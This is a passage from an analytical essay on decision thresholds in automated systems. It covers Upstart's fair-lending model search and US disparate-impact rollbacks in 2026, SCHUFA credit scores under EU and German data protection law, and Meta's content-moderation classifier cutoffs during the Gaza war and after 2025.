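When the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. It had also developed a newer search method, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds back corrections during training. Because of the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it only when the AIR fell below 0.80, the old hiring ratio. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search. The monitor had not validated the new method but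 recommended using it for all searches if it worked.

### Removing disparate impact in 2026

In April 2023 an official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, called rigorous searches for less discriminatory models a critical part of compliance. Three years later the bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Lenders must still avoid disparate treatment, but they no longer have a reason under the regulation to calculate an AIR or look for another Model 2.

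The decisive document on employment was the Justice Department opinion of June 9. In it, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to Title VII was unconstitutional because it held employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. The office would keep disparate-impact liability, but only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination and only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the unequal results and that an equally effective alternative existed, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

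The opinion concerns jobs, but a comparable standard in lending would have settled the Upstart dispute in the company's favour, because an alternative predicted to reduce investors' profit by 3.6% is at best debatable.

The Uniform Guidelines are still in effect but may soon be rescinded. In July the EEOC listed their rescission among its plans, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion, but still requires hiring methods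 to be related to the job.

Supporters of removal argue that the doctrine pushes organisations towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer worried about lawsuits has a reason to adjust its decisions until the racial totals look safe. The Office of Legal Counsel points to New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The office also considers measures that never mention race to be intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, a lender that chose Model 2 because it raised the AIR for Black applicants might face a claim.

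The objection has some force against using a fixed ratio as a target, since a manager can reach 0.80 by changing individual decisions. It has less force against the monitor's search, because every applicant would have faced the same model and cutoff, and the monitor would not have recommended a meaningfully less accurate version. Still, the monitor did select among models by their racial effects, and people who think any such selection is wrong will object however accurate the model is.

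The case for keeping disparate impact is stronger for automated systems than it was for diplomas and paper tests, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and its developers may not be able to explain how. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes this argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons employers do not understand, and the doctrine tests whether a tool measures what the job requires. Burrows sees existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold employers accountable until Congress passes new laws. Upstart's case supports the argument. The checks for disparate treatment found no clear problem, but the search prompted by the AIR found a model with a smaller racial gap and the same ability to predict default.

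Rescinding the guidelines could also hurt some employers. According to the National Law Review, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims. Employers would keep their defence of business necessity but lose the officially approved method of proving it. Courts might go on using the old validation principles, and an employer that had thrown away its records would then have trouble defending itself.

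The law on disparate impact is less settled in credit. Lower courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on them. Borrowers can still sue and argue that the statute itself covers such claims, but they would not have the regulation's support, and the Act protects lenders that follow the bureau's rules in good faith. The Fair Housing Act is a stronger basis for these claims because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. It applies to mortgages, refinancing and home improvement loans, but not to most of the personal loans people get through Upstart.

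State law can also apply to those loans. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included failing to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. A company that lends nationwide with a single model may therefore have to keep testing it for every state, whatever the federal regulation requires.

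## The German credit score SCHUFA and who makes the decision

German lenders, like Upstart's partner banks, rely on another company's predictions, but that company usually has no stake in the loan. SCHUFA, a private credit bureau, sells scores to banks, phone companies and online shops, which use them to judge whether a customer will pay. It stores data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaint review by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations.

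SCHUFA computes the score and the lender chooses the cutoff, which is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey recommended. But this can leave a rejected customer without a proper explanation. The lender can say that SCHUFA produced the score by a method the lender does not know, and SCHUFA can say that it only supplied information and the lender refused the loan. Blasek (2025) drew a diagram for a legal conference showing a customer who asks both companies and gets a proper explanation from neither. EU law gives people special rights against automated decisions, so it matters a good deal which of the two companies makes one.

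### Article 22 and a refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

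The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected the formula and weights for that reason in 2014. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

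OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether computing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

### "Draws strongly"

On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21) that a credit bureau that computes a score automatically makes an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

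The judges based their ruling on three points. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was plainly automated. And the score significantly affected the person, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The court read the article broadly mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything. The bank might have to give an explanation but would generally lack the information to do so. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was calculated.

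This is a convincing reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores. It is less clearly a reason to treat a score as a decision, since SCHUFA refuses nobody and may not know what cutoff the bank uses. The Court could instead have required banks to get an explanation from SCHUFA before relying on its scores. Its ruling went much further than requiring an explanation, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. SCHUFA normally has no contract with the people it scores, so it depended on a German statute for an exception. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to Wiesbaden.

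"Draws strongly" is itself a standard, and the Court gave no figure for it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants who score below its cutoff, but 60 of those 95 would have failed its income test anyway. The score then changed the outcome for only 35. The phrase "in almost all cases" resembles the first figure, which suggests strong reliance, but the second measures how often the score made the difference. Only the lender has the records to calculate either figure.

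The result can also vary by lender, because the Court's test depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score. A phone company that automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff draws strongly on it, while a mortgage bank that also examines income, savings and collateral may not. Under this test, SCHUFA could be making a decision when it sends a person's score to the phone company, but only passing on information when it sends the same score to the bank.

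### What a claimant has to prove

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews three rulings in which German courts disagreed about how to apply the test. The regional court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that an abstract risk that the score would decisively influence a decision was enough. In March 2025 the Bamberg court relied on letters from banks and the fact that companies pay for the score, and awarded the claimant €1,000. A month later the Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive because of SCHUFA's central position in the credit market. It found that SCHUFA had not rebutted this presumption and awarded the claimant €3,000. The Bayreuth judges thought it very unusual for a customer to be accepted despite a negative SCHUFA result in highly automated mass business, although large loans might be different. SCHUFA announced appeals in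 all three cases.

Appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific evidence that the score had determined a particular decision. They pointed out that the Court of Justice had created no general presumption, and that German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. In July 2025, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) applied the same reasoning to injunctions. According to the headnote of another Bavarian decision, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough, which contradicts the Leipzig court.

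Both approaches have a defect. If an abstract risk is enough, nearly every score a bureau sells counts as a decision, and the word "strongly" adds nothing. If the customer must prove how the bank used the score, few customers will succeed, because banks don't publish their lending rules.

On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice took a middle position on how much SCHUFA must explain about its credit scores. Four people had wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at their scores. In 2023 SCHUFA sent them tables containing scores, rating levels, estimated probabilities of payment and the types of data used (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The Dresden appeal court ordered SCHUFA to provide more information. The federal judges set aside the Dresden rulings and sent the cases back because SCHUFA owes the fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences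 (Nicolas 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*).

However, they made that condition fairly easy to meet. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. As Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, an outsider could rarely prove how much weight the company had given the score. If the claimants meet the condition, the 2023 tables were inadequate, but the Dresden court still has to decide what else they should have contained.

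The presumption means that claimants don't have to make a measurement they could not make. It also changes who needs to know the cutoff. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would probably have to show that the lender had other grounds for refusing, and only the lender can supply that evidence. It is also unclear how much time "soon afterwards" allows.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a similar question. A company asked on appeal whether a person's right to an explanation must concern a specific decision, or whether it was enough that the company might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one. On June 11, 2026, the court applied the "draws strongly" test to the right to an explanation and annulled the lower court's ruling.

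### Two regulators and two kinds of company

Some cases can be decided without a presumption. On August 29, 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian regulator on behalf of a person who had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. The decisive input was a score from KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau.

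The regulator decided in September 2025 that both companies had made automated decisions, but it treated them differently. The supplier could keep its automatic screening under the contract exception, because it was screening someone who wanted a contract with it. KSV1870 had no contract with the applicant, no explicit consent and no statute authorising it, so the regulator prohibited it from computing this person's score for automated decisions without consent. Both companies had also given the applicant too little information.

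In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it had rejected credit card applications automatically and answered requests for an explanation with boilerplate. The company had refused the applicants itself, so the authority did not need the SCHUFA judgment to find that it had made a decision. A lender that automates its refusals therefore has its own duties, whatever the credit bureau's duties are.

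### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice said more about what an explanation must contain on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun and Bradstreet, a credit bureau, had automatically assessed her as too great a risk, and she wanted to know why.

The Court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company might satisfy the duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. It cannot withhold all information by claiming trade secrets. It must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the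 company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

Two months later, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) imposed a similar requirement, ordering SCHUFA to state what the claimant's score would have been without each item of data.

Such an explanation may not include the cutoff. Suppose a phone company rejects everyone who scores below 600, and an applicant scores 580. The bureau could explain that she would have scored 595 with one fewer credit inquiry. This explains the score, but it doesn't tell the applicant that she needed another 20 points, or that she would still have been rejected with one fewer inquiry. To tell her that, somebody has to explain the refusal rather than the score.

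The judgment probably supports a demand that a lender disclose its cutoff if its refusal of credit was fully automated, because comparing the score with a cutoff is part of the procedure the lender applied. But the Court did not rule on cutoffs. A lender could object that publishing its cutoff would invite applicants to manipulate their data, and could claim it as a trade secret. Under the judgment, a regulator or court would then have to examine the cutoff and decide whether the lender must disclose it. A credit bureau could not meet the same demand because it doesn't have the lender's cutoff.

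### The score introduced in March 2026

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score on March 17, 2026. Previously it adjusted a basic score up or down for each industry, and the people it scored could not reproduce the result. The new score, which ranges from 100 to 999, is the sum of points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists criteria including payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, time at the current address, recent inquiries for financial products, and current loans.

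Payment history carries the most weight. SCHUFA awards 264 points for having no payment default on record and 100 for a default that the customer has since settled. The other eleven criteria can contribute up to 735 points in total, so someone with a settled default can score at most 835.

Suppose an applicant gets 450 points from those eleven criteria. The table shows their score with and without one settled default, and what three lenders would do. The 450 points and the lenders' cutoffs are invented.

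| | No default | One settled default |
|---|---|---|
| Other eleven criteria | 450 | 450 |
| Payment history | 264 | 100 |
| Score | 714 | 550 |
| Online shop, cutoff 500 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bank A, cutoff 600 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Bank B, cutoff 720 | Refuses | Refuses |

The applicant can check every figure above the last three rows and see that the old default lowered the score by 164 points. This improves on what OQ received and comes close to the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described in the Dun and Bradstreet case. But the applicant cannot see the cutoffs. With the settled default, 50 more points would change Bank A's decision in the applicant's favour but not Bank B's.

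The new scale also drops the estimated probability that the person would pay, which was included in the tables SCHUFA sent out in 2023. SCHUFA says it replaced percentages with points for clarity, and points are easier to add. But a lender cannot tell from a total of 714 alone how often people with that score fail to pay, and it needs to know this to set its cutoff by expected cost.

For now, many lenders use a different score from the one applicants see. SCHUFA reports that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have adopted the new score, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain approval before switching, so SCHUFA has allowed until the end of 2028 for the change. Until then, an applicant may check all twelve criteria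 of the new score and still be refused credit based on a score calculated another way.

### Complaints about the new score

The vzbv review draws on cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695 and felt harmed by it. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as signs of risk. Several people lost points for changing banks or moving house, or received only general replies when they asked SCHUFA about their own case. One man who disputed the recorded age of his address was told to supply an official certificate at his own expense.

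Advisers select such cases because they are striking, and vzbv warns that they don't show how common the problems are. They also don't show that the score predicts badly. A rich man who has rarely borrowed gives a bureau little evidence about how he repays loans, and his savings are for the bank to consider. But if the bank applies a fixed cutoff first and his score falls below it, the bank never considers his savings.

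The 22-year-old's objection is harder to answer. A criterion such as the age of the oldest credit card may well predict repayment, but no 22-year-old can have held a card for 15 years, so the score disadvantages young people as a group without using their date of birth.

There is also little public information about errors in the underlying data. The German government (Bundesregierung) was asked how many credit bureau entries are wrong or unlawful, and replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no information. It is funding a study of fairer and more open credit scoring, which is due to run until the end of 2026.

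### The rules since November 2026

Germany responded to the 2023 judgment with a new section of its data protection act, § 37a, which took effect on November 20, 2026. Its text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It uses the exception for decisions authorised by national law, so a bureau may compute and sell scores even when lenders draw strongly on them. In return, the bureau must meet conditions:

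- It may not use age, sex, names, addresses, social network data, bank account transactions or especially sensitive data such as health information.
- On request, it must disclose the data and criteria it used, the relative weight of those that most affected the score, how informative the score is, and who received it.

People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human being make it.

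As written, the duty to disclose does not depend on proof that the score was decisive. If the duty is valid, a customer who wants the weights will no longer need the presumption that the Federal Court of Justice created a month earlier. But it may not be valid in full. The exception in Article 22 lets member states regulate automated decisions, and a score that nobody draws on strongly is not an automated decision. A bureau could argue that Germany had no power to add duties for those scores.

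The scope of the ban on address data is also unclear. The old law prohibited only scores based exclusively on addresses, and Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, asked parliament to keep that rule, but parliament refused. Time at the current address is one of SCHUFA's twelve criteria, and § 37a does not define address data, so a court may have to decide whether the ban covers how long someone has lived at an address. The law also bans the use of age, but its list of banned data does not include the age of a person's oldest bank account.

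§ 37a does not require anyone to publish a cutoff. The first question vzbv wants legislators to settle is still how consumers can find out what effect a score has on their chances of getting a loan or a phone contract.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from the same day, comes closer to an answer because its duties fall on the lender. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower's obligations are "likely to be met". This phrase also lacks a number, which the lender can supply by setting a cutoff. If the assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, including a review of the decision and an explanation of the processing and how it affected the outcome. This right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve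 each refusal. A lender would find it hard to explain how a score affected the outcome without at least saying that the score was too low, although the directive does not expressly require it to say by how much.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document accuracy and make human oversight possible, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027. The Act may not cover SCHUFA's simplified score, since it is debatable whether adding up twelve sets of points counts as artificial intelligence.

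Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. It would mainly help lenders and other companies that deal directly with the applicant, unlike KSV1870, which lost because it had no contract with the applicant.

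## Meta's removal thresholds during the Israel-Hamas war

SCHUFA sells scores but does not set its customers' cutoffs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds its own classifiers, chooses their cutoffs and hears the first appeal. It can therefore make a rule stricter or looser in practice without changing the wording. In October 2023 it made enforcement stricter for posts from Israel and Gaza by lowering the confidence its systems required before acting. In January 2025 it announced that it would loosen enforcement by requiring more confidence before its filters removed any content.

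### Lower thresholds after October 7

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign that had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December, according to the health ministry there. Violent posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta lowered the score at which its classifiers removed content under its policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language.

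Much of what the public knows about Meta's removal thresholds during the war comes from the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, one of two decisions on the war that the Board published in December 2023. The Board is an independent body that Meta set up to review selected content decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta said it lowered the thresholds for safety. Lower thresholds would catch more prohibited posts when there were too few people to review them, but would also remove more posts wrongly. The Board's decisions don't include the threshold values from before or after the change.

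Meta was also under political pressure. The European commissioner Thierry Breton had warned Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about illegal content on their platforms, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content*. In October Meta announced one lower threshold, for limiting the spread of "potentially violating and borderline content", which is a milder action than removal (Reuters, *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war*, 2023).

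The best-known figures, from the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), concern another mild action, hiding comments on Instagram. Meta's systems normally hid a comment if they were 80% certain that it was hostile speech, which includes harassment and incitement to violence. After the attack, managers lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the region. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's story, the change worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold to 25%, but only there. A spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so a lower threshold was needed to match the results elsewhere. Muslim employees objected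 on an internal forum, where one wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

### What the lower numbers imply

If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the cost formula would show how much weight each cutoff gave to wrongly hiding a comment. The last column of the table shows how much the odds that a comment was hostile would have to rise for the new cutoff to be as strict as the old one. For comparison, Meta required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser for suspected fraud.

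| Cutoff | Where | Harm of hiding an innocent comment, compared with missing a hostile one | Rise in the odds that would justify the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal setting | 4 times as bad | None |
| 40% | Much of the region | Two-thirds as bad | 6-fold |
| 25% | Palestinian territories | One-third as bad | 12-fold |

If the scores were calibrated, 60% to 75% of the extra comments that Meta hid by lowering its threshold from 40% to 25% would have been innocent. To match results across regions, Meta also treated identical scores differently, hiding a comment that scored 30% if it came from Ramallah but not if it came from Lebanon. A higher share of hostile comments in one place would not justify the difference, because calibrated scores would already reflect that share.

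A better defence of the lower cutoffs is that the scores were no longer calibrated. Engineers had trained the classifier on peacetime comments, few of them hostile, so it would underestimate hostility in a war. Under Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, if the odds of a comment being hostile rose twelvefold, a comment scoring 25% would really be 80% likely to be hostile. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but the defence depends on how much the hostile share grew. The correction also assumes that innocent comments look the same as before, but during a war, people who mourn or report an attack use many of the same words as people who celebrate it.

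### The Al-Shifa video

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed just after a strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa hospital. It showed people lying injured or lifeless, including a child with a severe head injury. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged news and human rights organisations.

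Meta's rule on graphic content banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting. It allowed footage of violent deaths, but only for adults and behind a warning screen. The classifier therefore had to distinguish exposed organs from other severe wounds. It gave the video a high score, and Meta's systems removed the post without human review. When the user appealed, the systems rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule.

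The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not determine whether the video showed internal organs, but that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness of the violence. Meta restored the video for adults and stored a copy in a database of known videos, so that its systems would also leave identical uploads up with a warning.

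A classifier score caused the error and also decided the appeal, so the appeal was unlikely to correct it. The phrase "high confidence" suggests that the old threshold might have removed the video too, and the Board said only that the lower one may have made matters worse. The gap between the policy's purpose and its detailed rules mattered at least as much, and no change to the threshold would have fixed it. The purpose allowed graphic footage that raised awareness, but the rule on internal organs did not let reviewers choose a warning screen, and the automated systems did not appear able to choose one either.

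### Necessity and proportionality

The Board judges Meta by the test that international law applies to governments, because Meta has voluntarily committed to respecting human rights. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must follow clear rules, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. To meet the last requirement, the restriction must protect someone, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and not be excessive for the interest at stake.

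Meta's rule had the legitimate aims of protecting the privacy of the people shown and the health of minors. But a warning screen would have achieved them less intrusively than removing the video, because adults could still have chosen whether to watch. The Board also objected that Meta excluded the restored video from recommendations to adults, which reduced its audience without giving viewers much more protection.

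The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but not a policy of erring towards removal when footage condemns or documents possible war crimes. Meta had withheld "strikes", the penalties that can lead to a suspension, for some automatic removals, which the Board thought helped but was not enough. As of December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta still had not restored the old thresholds. In October, terrorists had used social media to broadcast their atrocities, but by November journalists had little access to Gaza and ordinary people's videos were an important source of news. Even if the lower thresholds had been necessary in the first week, Meta needed a new justification for keeping them.

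The test can rule out removal where a warning would be enough, but it cannot determine whether a cutoff should be 60% or 70%. The Board urged Meta to publish figures that would help with that decision, namely how many posts its systems remove under each policy and what share of those removals human reviewers later reverse.

The Board's other decision concerned a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had removed the video and later restored it with a warning. According to the Oversight Board's summary, Meta began to allow such videos around October 20, but until November 16 it allowed them only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, which are meant to protect certain users from mistaken removals.

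The Board attached no formal recommendations to either decision, so Meta told reporters there would be no further updates, according to PBS. The rulings decided what happened to two videos but did not require Meta to change its thresholds.

### Did the lower thresholds work?

The strongest evidence for the lower thresholds is the internal finding, known only through the Journal's reporting, that a 40% cutoff had reduced hostile comments in several countries. The figures Meta published are weaker evidence. In three days the company removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew and Arabic, according to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023), and the removal rate under its dangerous organisations policy rose sevenfold. But that policy was not one of the four with lower thresholds, and removals would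 have risen anyway because people were posting more violent material.

Evidence of wrongful suppression is easier to find, but it is hard to attribute the suppression to the thresholds. For The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), journalists created 82 Instagram accounts and posted photographs under a new hashtag. After a week, only six of 19 photographs of tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings had ever appeared on the hashtag's page, compared with over 95% of other posts. None of the war photographs showed casualties. Over several rounds, war photographs were 8.5 times as likely as other posts to be missing, and Meta declined to explain why. The test was small, and Instagram's hashtag pages behaved erratically throughout. The results show a penalty on pictures of the war, including pictures of Israeli tanks, rather than on one side's opinions.

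Such penalties also change what people post. Dooz, a local news outlet in Nablus, stopped publishing pictures of tanks, checkpoints and soldiers, and began to call Hamas "the Greens" to avoid automatic filters. Its editor, Jalaa Abuarab, told The Markup that people who later search for the war's usual terms will not find this reporting. Removal can also destroy evidence. Meta keeps rule-breaking content for a year, and the Board wanted it to preserve possible evidence of war crimes for longer.

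The lower removal thresholds covered all languages, but the classifiers were not equally good. In 2022, an audit that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta then built a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. According to the Journal's report, as quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), Meta had not been using this classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data, so lowering its threshold would have had no effect there. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh said it had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew that remained online, while Instagram hid comments consisting only of Palestinian flags. Meta said it hid flags only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules.

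In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts to moderators who understood the dialect, according to its final update on the BSR audit (Meta, 2025). But Meta abandoned a proposal to track how common attacks on particular groups are, citing limited resources. Without that measurement, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's systems miss more hatred of Jews or of Palestinians.

### Higher thresholds from January 2025

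In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the opposite change. Meta would require more confidence before removing content, focus its filters on illegal content and severe violations, and usually wait for a user's report before acting on less severe ones. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him acknowledging that "we’re going to catch less bad stuff", but he said Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

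Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. It did this by raising thresholds, switching off error-prone systems and sometimes requiring several reviews. Removals fell in a range of policy areas, as did the number of posts restored on appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in US mistakes at more than 75%.

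Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals, even if its classifiers are no better. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts and 150 of those removals are mistakes. If mistakes then fall by 75%, to about 38, and make up 9% of all removals, Meta is removing about 420 posts. Accuracy has improved, but correct removals have fallen from 850 to about 380.

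Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore more informative than a count of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for the first time, reporting precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This is a modest improvement on the estimate for December 2024.

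Precision doesn't count the prohibited posts that Meta misses. To track those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to prohibited content. Prevalence stayed about the same for most policies. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more.

| | Late 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
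|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of views | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |

The share roughly tripled, but higher thresholds do not explain all of the increase. Meta attributed the first increase partly to users sharing more violent material and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and the second-quarter increase to those efforts alone. It attributed the third-quarter figure largely to new training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in automatic detection, and says later reports will use AI to help measure prevalence. The figures for 2024 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable.

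In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automatic detection would have uneven consequences, especially in countries at war. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video that contained hate speech against refugees.

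### Automated review in 2026

Meta is now using large language models to replace many of the people who review posts. By June 2026 the models handled about half of review requests, and Meta wanted to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models find 10% more violations than human reviewers do and make 13% fewer mistakes. Some employees think the company is moving too quickly and supervising the models too little.

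If the models are that accurate, they could relieve the shortage of reviewers that Meta gave as a reason for lowering thresholds in 2023. But they could also repeat the Al-Shifa problem if one automated system reviews another's decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that when people lose their accounts by mistake, AI often handles the appeal too.

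Brazil's electoral court has gone further than the Oversight Board could. During the October 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The court ordered Meta to treat them equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. In response, Meta promised, among other measures, human review within two hours whenever its systems restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Prosecutors told the court that Meta still had not explained, as ordered, how its AI treats content about each candidate. As of early November, the court had not decided whether to impose the fine.

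## Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers suspected of fraud

Meta also uses classifiers to decide which businesses may advertise on its platforms. Removing an ordinary post costs Meta very little, but a banned advertiser stops paying, whether or not it was committing fraud. Meta set the cutoff for these bans at a 95% likelihood of fraud and separately limited how much revenue its enforcement staff could give up.

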